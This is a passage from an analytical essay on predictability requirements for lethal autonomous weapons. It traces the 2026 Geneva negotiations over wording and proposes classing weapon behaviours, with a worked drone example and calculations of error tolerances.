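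Israel wanted to return to the critical functions and delete the half of the clause about effects. It argued that requiring predictable effects might suggest a degree of certainty that IHL does not require. For the same reason, it asked the group to remove the word "anticipated" from the separate prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit. In Israel's view, the law requires reasonable efforts to assess expected civilian harm from the information reasonably available before an attack, and unexpected events, which are common on a battlefield, do not make a weapon unlawful.

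Austria replied that the prohibition fully reflected existing law. The next day, Switzerland asked how anyone could comply with IHL, for instance when assessing collateral damage, without being able to predict the system's effects.

Switzerland's question is hard to answer if the clause covers only the critical functions, since a commander can know what a weapon will attack without knowing who is nearby. But Israel is right that no designer can guarantee a weapon's effects. Its objection is to requiring certainty, and adding a word such as "reasonably" would answer that objection while keeping effects in the clause. Israel itself proposed a similar qualifier for the critical functions, "sufficiently predictable".

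The United Kingdom took a middle position. It wanted to insert "anticipated" before "effects", and to use the second half of the clause to make a system's performance, behaviour and outputs explainable to the people who decide on its development and use. This would have restored the human audience named in the earlier wording. But "anticipated effects" are by definition effects somebody already expects, and a predictability requirement matters most for effects nobody has thought of.

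Whether a weapon's functions or its effects must be predictable also determines who has to assess them, since engineers can test the functions but usually only the commander knows the place and time of the attack.

### "Adequately", "sufficiently" or nothing

The chair removed "adequately" in August to address concerns about ambiguous wording. Türkiye objected that absolute predictability "is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems". It argued that, without a qualifier, states might read the clause as requiring a guarantee that nobody can give for any complex system, "human operated or otherwise". It asked for the clause to include "adequately", "sufficiently" or "to the extent feasible".

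France also wanted a qualifier, because total explainability may be neither possible nor necessary for weapons that use machine learning. It noted that the group's 2023 report had already used such language. Singapore supported restoring "adequately" or "sufficiently" because delegations kept asking what standard the clause set. Japan backed the French proposal, and the United Kingdom preferred "sufficiently" for consistency with other parts of the text. Australia wanted systems to be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to ensure that their functioning and effects comply with IHL.

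Few of the clause's defenders thought they were asking for certainty. Norway considered a qualifier unnecessary, since nobody reading the clause in good faith would take it to require certainty, but was ready to consider one if that helped others. Pakistan said on 3 September that it did not seek absolute predictability, which it agreed nobody could achieve, and that it was open to any qualifier.

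The disagreement about degree was therefore much narrower than it sounded. Both sides accepted that predictability has limits, and neither proposed a figure or a method for setting one. Restoring "adequately" would have ruled out the absurd reading, but weapons testers still would not have known when to stop testing. Australia's explanation adds a purpose by which to judge adequacy, so that a weapon is predictable enough if the person responsible can use the prediction to make a lawful decision.

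The proposed qualifiers also set different standards. "Adequately" and "sufficiently" refer to what the user needs, while "to the extent feasible" refers to what engineers can achieve. Suppose the best available recognition software still unpredictably confuses ambulances with troop carriers. A weapon that uses it might be as predictable as is feasible but not predictable enough to use on any street with ambulances. A state that chose "feasible" could field the weapon and claim to have met the clause.

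The group faced a similar choice in the paragraphs on bias, where the revised draft of 3 September asked states to prevent and mitigate bias "as feasible". Switzerland feared that this phrase left too much flexibility, and the United Kingdom thought it weakened the text. The United States then suggested removing the qualifier, and the chair agreed, observing that "should" already softened the sentence. By that reasoning, the predictability clause did not need a qualifier either, because it also used "should".

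### "Realistic" simulations

The paragraph that contained the predictability clause also dealt with testing. The December text called for "realistic simulations of their use in operational environments", but in August the chair removed "realistic" because states disagreed about what a realistic simulation was. The chair also explained that the group had adjusted the language over time to keep battlegrounds from becoming testing grounds.

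Ireland wanted the word "realistic" restored to the text on testing, saying that purely virtual simulations could not give reasonable certainty about how a system performs in varied and changing conditions. Mexico wanted tests to reflect the unpredictability of real combat, and Ukraine wanted them to reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Australia also favoured the word, saying that realistic simulations give people confidence in a system and inform their judgement about using it. Brazil preferred to keep "realistic" but could accept its removal. It warned against further changes that might suggest testing in real operations.

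Brazil's warning may have been aimed at Russia's proposal for testing "within simulations in the operational environment". The phrase could be read as describing trials in a war zone, although Russia said it was meant to make clear that the tests would be simulations. To avoid the ambiguity, the ICRC proposed that simulations should, as far as feasible, be representative of the expected operational environment and able to assess how the weapon performs in it. Several states, including Singapore, Belgium and Panama, supported this wording.

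The Utrecht delegation noticed that the word "variable" had also been removed from the description of the test environments. Without it, a state could test a weapon in a narrow range of conditions that did not match its actual use. The delegation suggested "representative and anticipated" environments. The United Kingdom doubted that simulations were always necessary, since other methods might establish a weapon's performance just as well.

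On 3 September Russia itself proposed "realistic simulations in the expected operational environments", which left little disagreement over substance. Everyone who spoke on the matter wanted tests that resembled the conditions of use, and nobody defended trials on live battlefields. "Representative" is still a better word for a requirement than "realistic", which could describe a convincing simulation of the wrong place. To check whether tests are representative, a tester can list the conditions in which a weapon will operate and see which of them the tests covered.

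### The last two days

The chair circulated a revised draft on the morning of 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the four terms as agreed language under IHL, while many attached great importance to them, and said that the amendments clarified what the concepts required. The new draft restored "adequately", but only before "reliable". "Predictable" now appeared without a qualifier in the second half of the clause, next to "traceable", and "explainable" was removed.

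According to the United Nations transcript for that afternoon, few delegations were happy with the result. Türkiye welcomed "adequately" but said the word was now in the wrong place to address the concern about predictability. Chile, Pakistan, Austria and Peru regretted the loss of "explainable", and Peru said it would ask for it back if others reopened the clause to delete terms. The United States preferred to delete the clause and thought rescuing it would take "quite a bit more work". Israel supported deletion and singled out "traceable".

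The states' positions also suggested a possible compromise. The United States wanted the paragraph to state its purpose, compliance with IHL. Pakistan and Ireland were willing to add this link, and Switzerland and Austria were open to studying the language. Pakistan, Austria, Belgium and others were also ready to adjust the wording or add qualifiers if "predictable" and "traceable" stayed. Such a clause would have called for weapons predictable enough for users to comply with IHL. The chair postponed the matter along with other unresolved paragraphs.

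On 4 September, Türkiye put on record its understanding that the set of elements created no new legal obligations and that its references to control and human judgement set no standards beyond IHL. The United Nations transcript shows that the chair then suspended the formal meeting, stopped the clock and sent the member states to another room to finish the text. They adopted the report by consensus that night. The Dutch foreign minister announced the next day that 128 states had agreed, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

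UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the adopted report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. That report is the source for the final wording, because the open meetings do not show what happened to "predictable" and "traceable" on the last evening. The 3 September wording is only a draft, including its prohibition on weapons with unforeseeable effects, which Russia and the United States still wanted to change.

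The following week, the chair presented the report to the committee preparing the convention's Review Conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair said that the measures to reduce risk rest on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. The United States had wanted to tie this general requirement to IHL, and it covers much of what predictability means for a user. Austria told the same committee that the result was "quite below our expectations", and said that important paragraphs had been deleted and a few delegations had introduced some fundamental changes at the last minute.

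### What the report left to the Review Conference

The report recommended that the Review Conference, due in November 2026, endorse the elements and decide how the group should continue. By then Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them parties to the convention. The ICRC urged states to start negotiating a binding instrument in 2027. Austria wanted the same and warned that another mandate only to discuss the subject would resolve none of the outstanding issues.

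Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted the group to remain a forum for discussion. Before the report's adoption, Türkiye had said the group's work should not become the basis for a legally binding instrument. The United Kingdom and China supported a new mandate that would build on the report but did not call for a treaty.

The report did not settle whether a future instrument would be binding. Its elements are not a treaty, so a state that wants its autonomous weapons to be predictable has to decide for itself which behaviours must be predictable and how much uncertainty to accept.

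## Choosing which behaviours must be predictable

The text adopted by states in September 2026 does not help with this choice. The final version dropped every reference to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). In November the Review Conference gave the group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, as A News reported. Anyone writing a predictability requirement in the meantime must work out from existing law which behaviours to cover.

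Under the rules on attacks, a behaviour has to be predictable only as far as the effects of the attack depend on it. The ICRC delegate took the same position on control in the Geneva debate of 1 September, saying, according to the United Nations transcript, that IHL does not necessarily demand direct human control over the weapon but requires people to control its effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. Someone writing a requirement can therefore list everything the weapon does without human action and sort these behaviours by how they bear on the facts that the operator must foresee.

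### Listing what the weapon does

*Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) distinguishes four functions that a weapon may or may not perform autonomously: trigger, targeting, navigation and mobility. Precision-guided munitions move and trigger by themselves, but a person chooses the target. The Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun finds targets with motion detectors, while people handle the other functions.

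Four functions are too few for a predictability requirement, because much can go wrong outside them, for instance when a weapon loses radio contact. The drafts of the GGE suggest further items, such as the number of engagements, the limits of area and time, and deactivation. A list that will serve for most weapons has twelve items:

- identifying objects
- selecting among them
- engaging them
- the number of strikes
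- staying inside the limits of area and time
- obeying a stop command
- conduct when communications fail
- conduct on a fault or in unfamiliar conditions
- navigation
- self-protection
- coordination with other units
- changes through learning

A good rule is to split an item whenever its parts would fall into different classes. Self-protection, for example, may mean turning away from an incoming missile or firing at whoever launched it, and these have very different effects.

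### The test and the three classes

A behaviour must be predictable if a change in it would change a fact that the operator must foresee: what the weapon may strike, where, when and how often, what civilian harm it may cause, and whether anyone can stop it. This test has to cover everything the weapon could do in the planned attack, not only what it usually does.

If no variation in a behaviour would change any of these facts, the behaviour is **free to vary**, and the requirement can ignore it. If some variation would, but the commander can set a limit within which they have already judged every outcome lawful, the behaviour must be **predictable within bounds**, and the operator needs to know only the limit.

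If no such limit exists, the behaviour must be **predictable case by case**. The operator must be able to say how the weapon will respond in every situation it can reasonably be expected to meet in this attack. These predictions are probabilistic, so each of these behaviours needs a tolerance.

A bound on a weapon's behaviour must hold in every case. A commander can let an aircraft roam over a valley without knowing its route only if it will turn back at the ridge every time, even in wind and under jamming.

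Armies already let subordinates decide how to carry out many of their orders. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes mission command, which NATO and many Western forces have adopted. The commander sets the intent, the constraints and the acceptable risk, and subordinates choose the method. Australian doctrine calls this "what not how". This supports leaving some of a weapon's behaviour open, but mission command also depends on mutual trust and a shared understanding of the task, and the paper answers "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of its principles. A lieutenant ordered to take a bridge will realise that nobody wants the school beside it shelled. A weapon has only the constraints that someone thought to write down, so they need to be more complete than a lieutenant's orders.

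The test also helps with a dispute from the September debate over whether a text on human control should mention the number of engagements. Denmark welcomed the deletion of this number, and China wanted to keep only the types of target from the list of possible limits. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered the number but wanted it named, because requiring a new authorisation after a set number of strikes is a practical way to keep the results in line with the commander's intent. Norway has the better case under this test, because twelve strikes can cause far more civilian harm than one, even if each target is lawful and the weapon never leaves its area.

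### What the user must know about the target profile

Identification has the strictest predictability requirement, because identifying an object differently changes what the weapon strikes. In *Article 36 Podcast episode 5* (Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi, 2021), Minor says that a commander needs to know what the target profile excludes, how its makers constructed it, and what will fall within it, including objects that nobody intends to hit. Moyes adds that users should be able to explain, before they use the system, which external conditions will trigger force at a particular time and place. He draws on European data protection law, which he says gives people subject to an automated decision the right to a meaningful explanation of it.

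The user of a radar-hunting munition can meet this standard by describing the signals it responds to. This is harder for the user of a camera system that has learned to recognise tanks from examples. Moyes objects that if nobody knows which features the software has picked up, the user can only say that it will attack things that look like tanks in some unexplained way, and cannot say what will trigger it by mistake. Moyes thinks that such a profile might be unacceptable, and that a profile which changes after activation is clearly unacceptable.

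The conclusion about changing profiles follows from the test, because what the weapon may strike would change after the last chance to judge it. The conclusion about learned profiles is less certain, because a user can foresee what a weapon will do without being able to explain it. A user with a list of thirty vehicles that the software confuses with tanks can predict more than a user with a clear explanation and no test results. But the list contains only what the testers thought to try. A learned profile can therefore be predictable case by case only for the kinds of object and the conditions that the tests covered, and the operator needs to know which those were.

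### Navigation and self-protection

On the last day of the Geneva session, Türkiye distinguished these functions from changes to the mission. Under a clause of December 2025, a weapon must not significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate said that the paragraph that apparently succeeded this clause does not preclude autonomous functions within parameters that a human being has authorised beforehand, "including for self-protection and navigation".

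This is sound for navigation, because an aircraft that flies around a storm inside its permitted area changes nothing the commander has judged. Self-protection is more mixed. Turning away or releasing decoys usually has no effect on what the weapon strikes, but firing back adds a target, and the gun that opened fire may be on the roof of a block of flats. Türkiye's wording would cover firing back if someone had authorised it in general terms before launch, even though the operator might have no idea what the weapon would shoot at. A requirement should treat any use of force as engagement, whatever its purpose.

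### A worked example

Suppose a commander plans to send two uncrewed aircraft, each carrying two missiles, to search 200 square kilometres of farmland for mobile air-defence launchers for two hours. The farmers have left, but a road with some civilian traffic crosses the area. A town lies to the west of the area and a national border to the east. The aircraft's recognition software was trained on images, and the enemy may jam the radio link.

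| Behaviour | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying | Case by case | Mistaking a coach or a combine harvester for a launcher changes what the aircraft strike. |
| Selecting | Within bounds | The commander has judged a strike on any launcher in the area lawful, so the aircraft may attack any of them. |
| Engaging | Case by case | Firing while a car passes the launcher changes the civilian harm. |
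| Number of strikes | Within bounds | The commander has judged up to four strikes, and the aircraft carry four missiles. |
| Staying inside the area and time limits | Case by case | The town and the border lie outside the area, and the farmers may return after two hours. |
| Obeying a stop command | Case by case | The operator must know until what moment a command will still prevent a strike. |
| Conduct when communications fail | Case by case | Nobody can cancel the attack once the link is down, so the operator must know beforehand whether it will continue. |
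| Conduct on a fault or in unfamiliar conditions | Within bounds | Nobody can list every fault, but the response can have a limit: no firing, and a return to a set landing place. |
| Navigation | Free to vary | Inside the limits, one route over empty farmland is as good as another. |
| Self-protection | Within bounds | The aircraft may turn or release decoys, but firing back would add a target that nobody has judged. |
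| Coordination | Within bounds | The aircraft may divide the search in any way, provided that neither attacks what the other has already hit. |
| Changes through learning | Case by case | A new target profile would undo the commander's judgement, so the software must not change during the flight. |

Only navigation is wholly free, but it accounts for most of what the aircraft do in those two hours.

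The row on stop commands needs more than a yes-or-no entry. Finland said in the September debate that every weapon has a point of no return, after which people can no longer abort the attack, but that an autonomous weapon's onboard software could still do so. An operator who relies on that software has to know what makes it abort, as well as when the radio command stops working. Singapore gave the example of air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person could hardly intervene meaningfully. There a stop command can end the firing but cannot save a particular aircraft, so the operator has to be able to predict the engagement itself more reliably.

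The operator needs to know what a weapon will do when it loses communications, whichever rule it follows. China mentioned that some small weapons deactivate automatically when they lose their connection. Another weapon might carry on, and a commander could lawfully prefer that where the sea is empty. A commander who does not know which will happen has no basis for deciding whether to launch within range of an enemy jammer.

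The limit on faults resembles one in the 2012 US directive on autonomous weapons. As Firlej and Taeihagh describe it, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement consistently with the operator's intentions should seek further input or end the engagement. If the link is down, the weapon can only end the engagement. The rule depends on the weapon detecting that something is wrong, and a failed engine is easier to detect than an unfamiliar scene. Recognition software can misread an unfamiliar object and report high confidence, in which case the rule is not triggered. The row on identification therefore has to cover unfamiliar scenes too.

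Israel's delegate argued that a human need not authorise every change a weapon makes to itself, since lawful updates may take place within predefined legal and technical constraints. The delegate proposed that the text prohibit only modifications "in a way that would violate IHL". The test permits updates within constraints the operator knows, because they are bounded behaviour, but Israel's wording does not require the operator to know them. The two aircraft could therefore learn in flight to attack fuel trucks as well, all of them lawful targets, when the commander had judged the harm from an attack that did not include them.

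### A harmless route that stops being harmless

Navigation is free in the example only because the area excludes the town and the border. If the area included them, the same route-planning software would belong in a stricter class.

Flying an armed aircraft into another state without its consent is a serious matter even if nothing happens there. The list of facts to foresee would miss a border crossing, because it comes from the rules on attacks. Ukraine's delegate reminded the group on 1 September that maritime law, air and space law and the law of state responsibility also apply. Whoever writes a requirement may therefore need to add facts that matter under law other than IHL.

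An autonomous aircraft's route can change its effects indirectly, by changing what it encounters. If the aircraft flies over a crowd, it may crash into people, or the enemy may shoot it down over them. Flying over a market also gives its recognition software many more objects to misidentify.

In both cases, the remedy is to draw the area so that every route inside it is acceptable, and then add a margin. An aircraft that flies at 50 metres a second and needs ten seconds to turn back can travel 500 metres in that time. If it may also misjudge its position by 500 metres, it can end up a kilometre past the line where it should have turned, so that line has to lie at least a kilometre inside the border. A margin works less well for crowds, because they move. The commander can shorten the flight to give the crowd less time to move, or treat the approach to any group of people as a case-by-case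 behaviour. If neither is possible, the area is unsuitable for that weapon.

### The order in which lawful targets are struck

If all the targets are lawful and the strikes do not affect one another, their order makes no difference. The chair of the Geneva talks drew a related distinction on 4 September, when explaining which weapons the text covered. According to the transcript, a "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation, whereas within a category of targets the system determines which objects to engage. A commander who has picked out a formation of eight tanks has already judged all eight, and can let the system choose their order with more confidence than a commander who has authorised "tanks".

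The order starts to matter when there are more targets than missiles. Suppose aircraft with three missiles attack five launchers to open a corridor for other aircraft, which requires destroying launchers A and B. If the weapons pick three launchers at random, only three of the ten possible combinations include both A and B, so the attack would open the corridor three times in ten. If the strikes also put civilians at risk, a commander who expected an open corridor would have judged proportionality on the basis of an advantage that the attack would probably not achieve. The commander should require the weapons to strike A and B first, and can then let them choose the third target.

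A strike can also change the conditions for the next one. Survivors may surrender, smoke may drift across the sensors, and families may flee along the roads. Where such changes are likely, the commander has properly judged only the first strike. Pausing after it and requiring a new authorisation, of the kind Norway had in mind, solves this better than prescribing the order of strikes.

### Weapons that affect one another

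Two weapons that each behave as they did in testing can produce a result that nobody expected, even if they exchange no messages. For example, one munition might hit a truck, and a second, which looks for hot engines, might find the burning wreck and attack it ten minutes later, when people have come to help.

The number of possible interactions grows much faster than the number of weapons. Ten weapons form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, not counting larger groups. Checking each weapon separately therefore becomes less informative as the group grows. Some designers want a weapon's function to come from such interactions. *Forged at the Edge of Chaos*, published in *Air & Space Operations Review*, contrasts familiar "direct function" weapons with "emergent function weapons", whose functions rely on behaviour that arises from the interaction of parts.

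It makes sense to apply the test to the whole group before applying it to each member. The commander can set bounds for the group, such as a total number of strikes, one area and one finishing time. If twenty munitions may each strike twice, the commander is authorising forty strikes and has to judge all forty. Identification still has to be judged case by case for every member, and identical weapons tend to make the same mistakes, so if one munition mistakes a school bus for a troop carrier, the other nineteen probably will too.

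Deciding what belongs to the group can be difficult. Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* warned that the draft's phrase "an integrated combination" could imply that one physical unit must contain all the functions, though in practice they may be more dispersed. A drone that finds a target, a program elsewhere that selects it and a missile battery that fires are one autonomous weapon for the purposes of the list, even if they belong to three different military units.

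### Surprising the enemy but not the operator

A predictability requirement concerns what the operator can foresee, so a weapon can meet it and still be hard for the enemy to predict, because the operator has information that the enemy lacks. Commanders want to keep that information from the enemy, who could place a gun under a known route or build decoys to match a known target profile.

Randomness is useful for behaviours that are free or bounded. If a commander has approved forty routes and the aircraft picks one at random, the commander loses nothing, because all forty were acceptable. An enemy who learned all forty would still have only a one-in-forty chance of guessing the right one. Randomness is useful in the same way for the time of arrival within a permitted hour, or for the order of strikes when the order does not affect the result.

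An armed force cannot use randomness to keep the enemy from predicting behaviours that its operators must predict case by case, since a weapon that identified targets partly at random would surprise its operator as much as the enemy. It has to rely on secrecy instead, hiding the target profile from the enemy while explaining it to its own operators. If the enemy recovers an unexploded munition and works out what triggers it, the resulting decoys will make the operator's predictions less reliable too. The armed force should then treat what it knew about how the weapon identifies targets as out of date.

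Some behaviours ought to be predictable to everyone. An ambulance driver or a soldier who wants to surrender needs to know what will make the weapon hold fire. Publishing these rules lets an unscrupulous enemy fake the signals for protection. Armies have faced the same problem since they began to honour the white flag and the red cross, and faking protection in order to attack is prohibited.

### Whether behaviours can be separated

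The whole procedure assumes that a weapon's behaviours can be examined one at a time. Wallach's account of complex adaptive systems seriously challenges this assumption. Wallach writes that such systems occasionally act unpredictably, have tipping points at which they reorganise fundamentally, and can have properties that are difficult or impossible to explain. Wallach also mentions "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for disasters in which nobody does anything wrong. If a single learned program steers the aircraft, searches the ground and recognises targets, an update that improves the steering may also change how the program recognises targets, so it would be a mistake to label navigation "free to vary".

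Designers can make some behaviours predictable by placing hard limits outside the learned program. A separate, much simpler device can check the clock, the position and the number of missiles fired, and block further firing when a limit is reached, whatever the learned program puts out. People can trust such a device without predicting the program. A counter that allows two shots, for example, has only three possible states, and testers can check them all. Similar devices can enforce the stop command and the rule for a lost link.

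How well this works depends on what the device can measure. An enemy would find it hard to falsify a clock's reading but can falsify satellite signals, and a position check that uses the navigation system's receiver will be wrong whenever the navigation is. Blocking an aircraft from firing can also have other effects, because the aircraft must still land or crash somewhere.

The reply largely fails for identification, because a simple device that could tell a launcher from a coach would make the learned program unnecessary. Outside limits can reduce the harm from a false identification, for instance by blocking all fire near a known hospital, but they cannot prevent the mistake. The autonomous weapons with the best records do very little, which is probably one reason for those records. In the 2024 ICRC conference talk that questioned the focus on predictability, Conroy gives ships' close-in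 defensive guns as an example of weapons that can be highly reliable "in a narrow range of lawful behaviours".

The objection therefore shifts the burden of proof to the designers. A behaviour should count as free only if they can show that it is separate from identification and engagement, through a different program, a hard limit or repeated tests. If they cannot, the whole learned program must be predictable case by case. For a large program this may be impossible, in which case the weapon does not meet the requirement.

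### Predictable harm

Conroy's talk in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) also raises the possibility that predictability is the wrong aim altogether. Conroy argues that people meticulously planned some of the most shocking harm to civilians that AI has enabled in current wars, and stayed involved throughout, while the AI "did exactly as asked". A weapon that attacked every vehicle on a road, including buses, could meet the requirements in nearly every row of the table above, because its operator would know precisely what it would do.

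This is true, so no one should assume that a predictable weapon is lawful. A commander who can foresee that buses will burn must not launch. Requiring foresight still has a modest benefit if the commander launches anyway, because the result is much harder to describe as a malfunction. Conroy's cases show that foresight does not restrain people who intend or accept the harm, but they are not evidence that commanders who want to spare civilians can manage without it.

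Conroy's worry is more pressing when applied to institutions. A ministry could spend years certifying that its weapons are predictable and come to treat the certificate as permission to use them. Conroy would put more effort into strengthening the legal reviews of new weapons, which examine whether anyone can use the weapon lawfully, and considers this the easiest improvement to make.

The requirement itself can also guard against this misuse. Bounded behaviours already have a safeguard, because a bound counts only if someone has judged every outcome inside it lawful. Case-by-case behaviours have none, since an operator can foresee an unlawful response as easily as a lawful one, so whoever writes the requirement has to state which responses are wrong. In the example, the entry for identification would require that the operator know what the aircraft will treat as a launcher, and that the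 aircraft not treat a coach as one.

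## Setting how predictable each behaviour must be

Sorting a weapon's behaviours into classes identifies the ones an operator must foresee, but a requirement must also state how predictable those behaviours have to be. IHL gives little guidance on this. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* describes many of the rules on targeting as open-textured, and their standard, the judgement of a "reasonable commander", leaves significant discretion to the people who apply them. Anyone writing a requirement therefore has to choose how to express the degree of predictability and a criterion for deciding what degree is enough.

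### The forms a degree can take

A tolerance is the probability allowed for a wrong outcome, and it works only if the requirement names that outcome. For the two aircraft that search farmland for air-defence launchers, "Identification must be 99 per cent correct" treats missing a launcher and attacking a coach as the same mistake, although missing a launcher loses the commander some military advantage and attacking a coach kills its passengers. Designers can often make one mistake less likely by making the other more likely, for instance by having the software hold fire unless the match is very close. Each mistake needs its own tolerance, and the one for attacking a coach should be much stricter. This form suits behaviours that must be predictable case by case.

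A **bound** forbids an outcome. For example, each aircraft may fire at most two missiles. Bounds suit behaviours that only have to stay within limits. A simple shot counter can enforce this one, but even a shot counter can break. "Never" in a requirement can therefore only mean that no input will make a working device permit the forbidden act. The chance that the device breaks needs a separate tolerance.

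A **confidence level** states how sure testers must be that a weapon's true error rate lies below the tolerance. Every tolerance should come with one, because a short run of trials without a mistake is weak evidence that a weapon is reliable. A weapon that errs one time in ten would still get through ten trials without a mistake about 35 per cent of the time. A higher confidence level requires more trials.

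The last form is a **qualitative judgement**. The ICRC uses it when it asks that a weapon's user be "reasonably satisfied" that the attack will not be indiscriminate. Such wording is a poor specification for a machine because people can reasonably interpret it differently when testing, as in the Geneva argument over "adequately". It suits questions that only the commander can answer, such as whether today's fog resembles the fog in the trials or whether the expected civilian harm is excessive.

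### Four yardsticks

A **fixed threshold** is the easiest standard to check, and states have already agreed on one under the same convention in which they discuss autonomous weapons. The technical annex to the United Nations' 1996 landmine protocol, *Amended Protocol II*, requires that no more than 10 per cent of activated anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. Engineers can test these mechanisms without knowing who will walk past the mine, which probably made agreement easier. An error rate for identifying targets depends much more on the surroundings.

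A fixed threshold also needs a justification, as a war-crimes case shows. In 1995 Croatian artillery shelled four towns, and the trial judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) treated every shell that landed more than 200 metres from a lawful target as evidence of an unlawful attack. In 2012 the appeal judges held unanimously that the trial judges had erred in deriving this figure, because the trial judgment indicated no evidence for it. Voudouri's *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač* reports that witnesses gave very different margins of error. One gave 18 to 60 metres for comparable guns, another 70 to 75 metres for one type of gun, and a third 400 metres for a first shot. The choice of margin mattered a great deal. General Gotovina's lawyers argued that at 400 metres only 13 of at least 1,205 shells would have counted as misses, according to tportal's *Gotovina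 defence*.

The performance of a **trained soldier** is an attractive alternative, because the weapon would often replace a soldier. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges critiques that rest on these weapons not being human, including the claim that machines can never comply with IHL because they lack human understanding and compassion. If only results matter, a soldier's error rate is a fair standard, but it is hard to measure. Few armies could state how often their soldiers mistake civilians for fighters in combat, and exercises may not show this because soldiers know that nobody will die. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* rejects direct comparisons between machines and people because people always choose, maintain and launch the machine. It recommends comparing people who use autonomous weapons with people who use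 ordinary ones, which is better because it also counts the operator's mistakes.

**Accepted weapons** offer another comparison. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that critics misunderstand distinction when they object that autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell lawful targets from protected ones. An ordinary bomb cannot tell them apart at all, yet its crew can use it lawfully. Armies have measured how far bombs and shells scatter around their aiming points, but a person chose those points, so the figures don't measure how often a weapon picks the wrong target. The closest comparison is with weapons that already find their own targets, but according to the ICRC, armies use most of these only where there are no civilians, so their record is weak evidence of how predictable a weapon would be over farmland with a road through it.

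The duty of precautions, which can oblige a commander to switch to a weapon that lets people intervene, supports the yardstick of the **least harmful feasible means**. A weapon meets it only if no other feasible option for the same attack is expected to harm civilians less. The ICRC also applies the duty to choices between two autonomous weapons. Of the four yardsticks, this one has the firmest basis in existing law, and it becomes stricter as better weapons appear. But it sets no minimum, so an army whose other weapons are all worse could approve a very bad one.

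A requirement can combine a fixed ceiling with this last comparison. Suppose the ceiling is one wrong strike in 1,000 missions, an autonomous aircraft achieves one in 2,000, and a piloted aircraft with the same missiles achieves one in 3,000. The autonomous aircraft meets the ceiling, but a commander who could feasibly send the pilot may still have to do so. The records of soldiers and accepted weapons are most useful as evidence for where to set the ceiling. Engineers can report the rate a weapon achieves, but whether that rate is acceptable is a political decision, which a named official should make and explain in writing.

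### From a mission to a single encounter

A commander's tolerance for wrong strikes over a whole mission has to be converted into an error rate per encounter, because testers measure single encounters. Suppose the weapon may strike a protected person or object on at most one mission in 1,000, and that it encounters 20 of them on each mission. If *p* is the chance of a wrong strike in one encounter, the chance of at least one in the mission is 1 − (1 − *p*)^20. When *p* is small, this is almost exactly 20 × *p*, so the allowed error per encounter is about 0.001 / 20 = 0.00005, or one in 20,000.

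The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The number of encounters is right.** If the mission meets 40 protected people or objects, the risk doubles to about one mission in 500.
- **Each encounter is equally risky.** An ambulance that looks a little like a launcher could account for the whole risk, while the other 19 objects are perfectly safe. The total would be the same, but the weapon would strike the ambulance once in 1,000 encounters instead of once in 20,000.
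- **Each object gives the weapon one chance to err.** If the aircraft passes every object five times and classifies it afresh each time, there are 100 chances, and the risk rises to about one mission in 200.
- **Every misidentification ends in a strike.** This errs on the side of caution, since a person may cancel the attack or the missile may miss.
- **The error rate in testing holds in the mission.** Fog or a new model of tractor could raise it.
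- **Misidentification is the only wrong outcome.** Harm to people standing near a real launcher needs a separate estimate.
- **Errors are independent**, so one mistake makes another no more likely.

Dividing by 20 is safe even without independence, because the chance of at least one wrong strike can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. Independence still matters most, because it gives assurance that wrong strikes will be rare, isolated events.

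### One fault in every aircraft

If a force flies 1,000 of these missions and errors are independent, it should expect about one wrong strike, and the chance of five or more is about 0.4 per cent.

Now suppose the software makes no random errors, but the current version has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a fault that makes it mistake white minibuses for launchers. Every mission encounters one white minibus among its 20 protected objects. The average risk is still one in 1,000 per mission and one in 20,000 per encounter, so the software meets the same tolerance. The force will most likely never strike anything protected. But if the fault is there, every mission will strike a minibus, and the force will make 1,000 wrong strikes unless someone stops it.

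*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) examines the potential for catastrophic accidents with weapons that choose their own targets. A shared fault could cause such an accident, depending partly on the pace of operations. If missions fly one after another and somebody inspects the results, the force can ground the fleet after the first minibus is hit. If 100 aircraft fly on the same night, they may strike 100 minibuses before anyone knows.

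The requirement should therefore set limits for the fleet as well as for each mission. It can cap the number of missions on a new software version until people have examined the results of the first few. It can also include a separate, much stricter tolerance for a single cause producing more than, say, three wrong strikes.

Requiring a second recognition program to agree before the weapon fires reduces errors only to the extent that the two programs fail on different objects. If each program misreads one protected object in 200 and their errors are independent, both will misread the same object only once in 40,000 encounters, which is within the tolerance. But if both learned from the same photographs, and none of these showed a minibus from above, both will probably misread the same minibus. In the worst case the pair has the same error rate as one program, 100 times the tolerance. The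 landmine protocol faces a similar problem and sensibly applies its figure of one in 1,000 to the two mechanisms in combination. A requirement for two recognition programs should also set the tolerance for the pair, and testers should measure the pair's combined error rate.

### Equal averages, different risks

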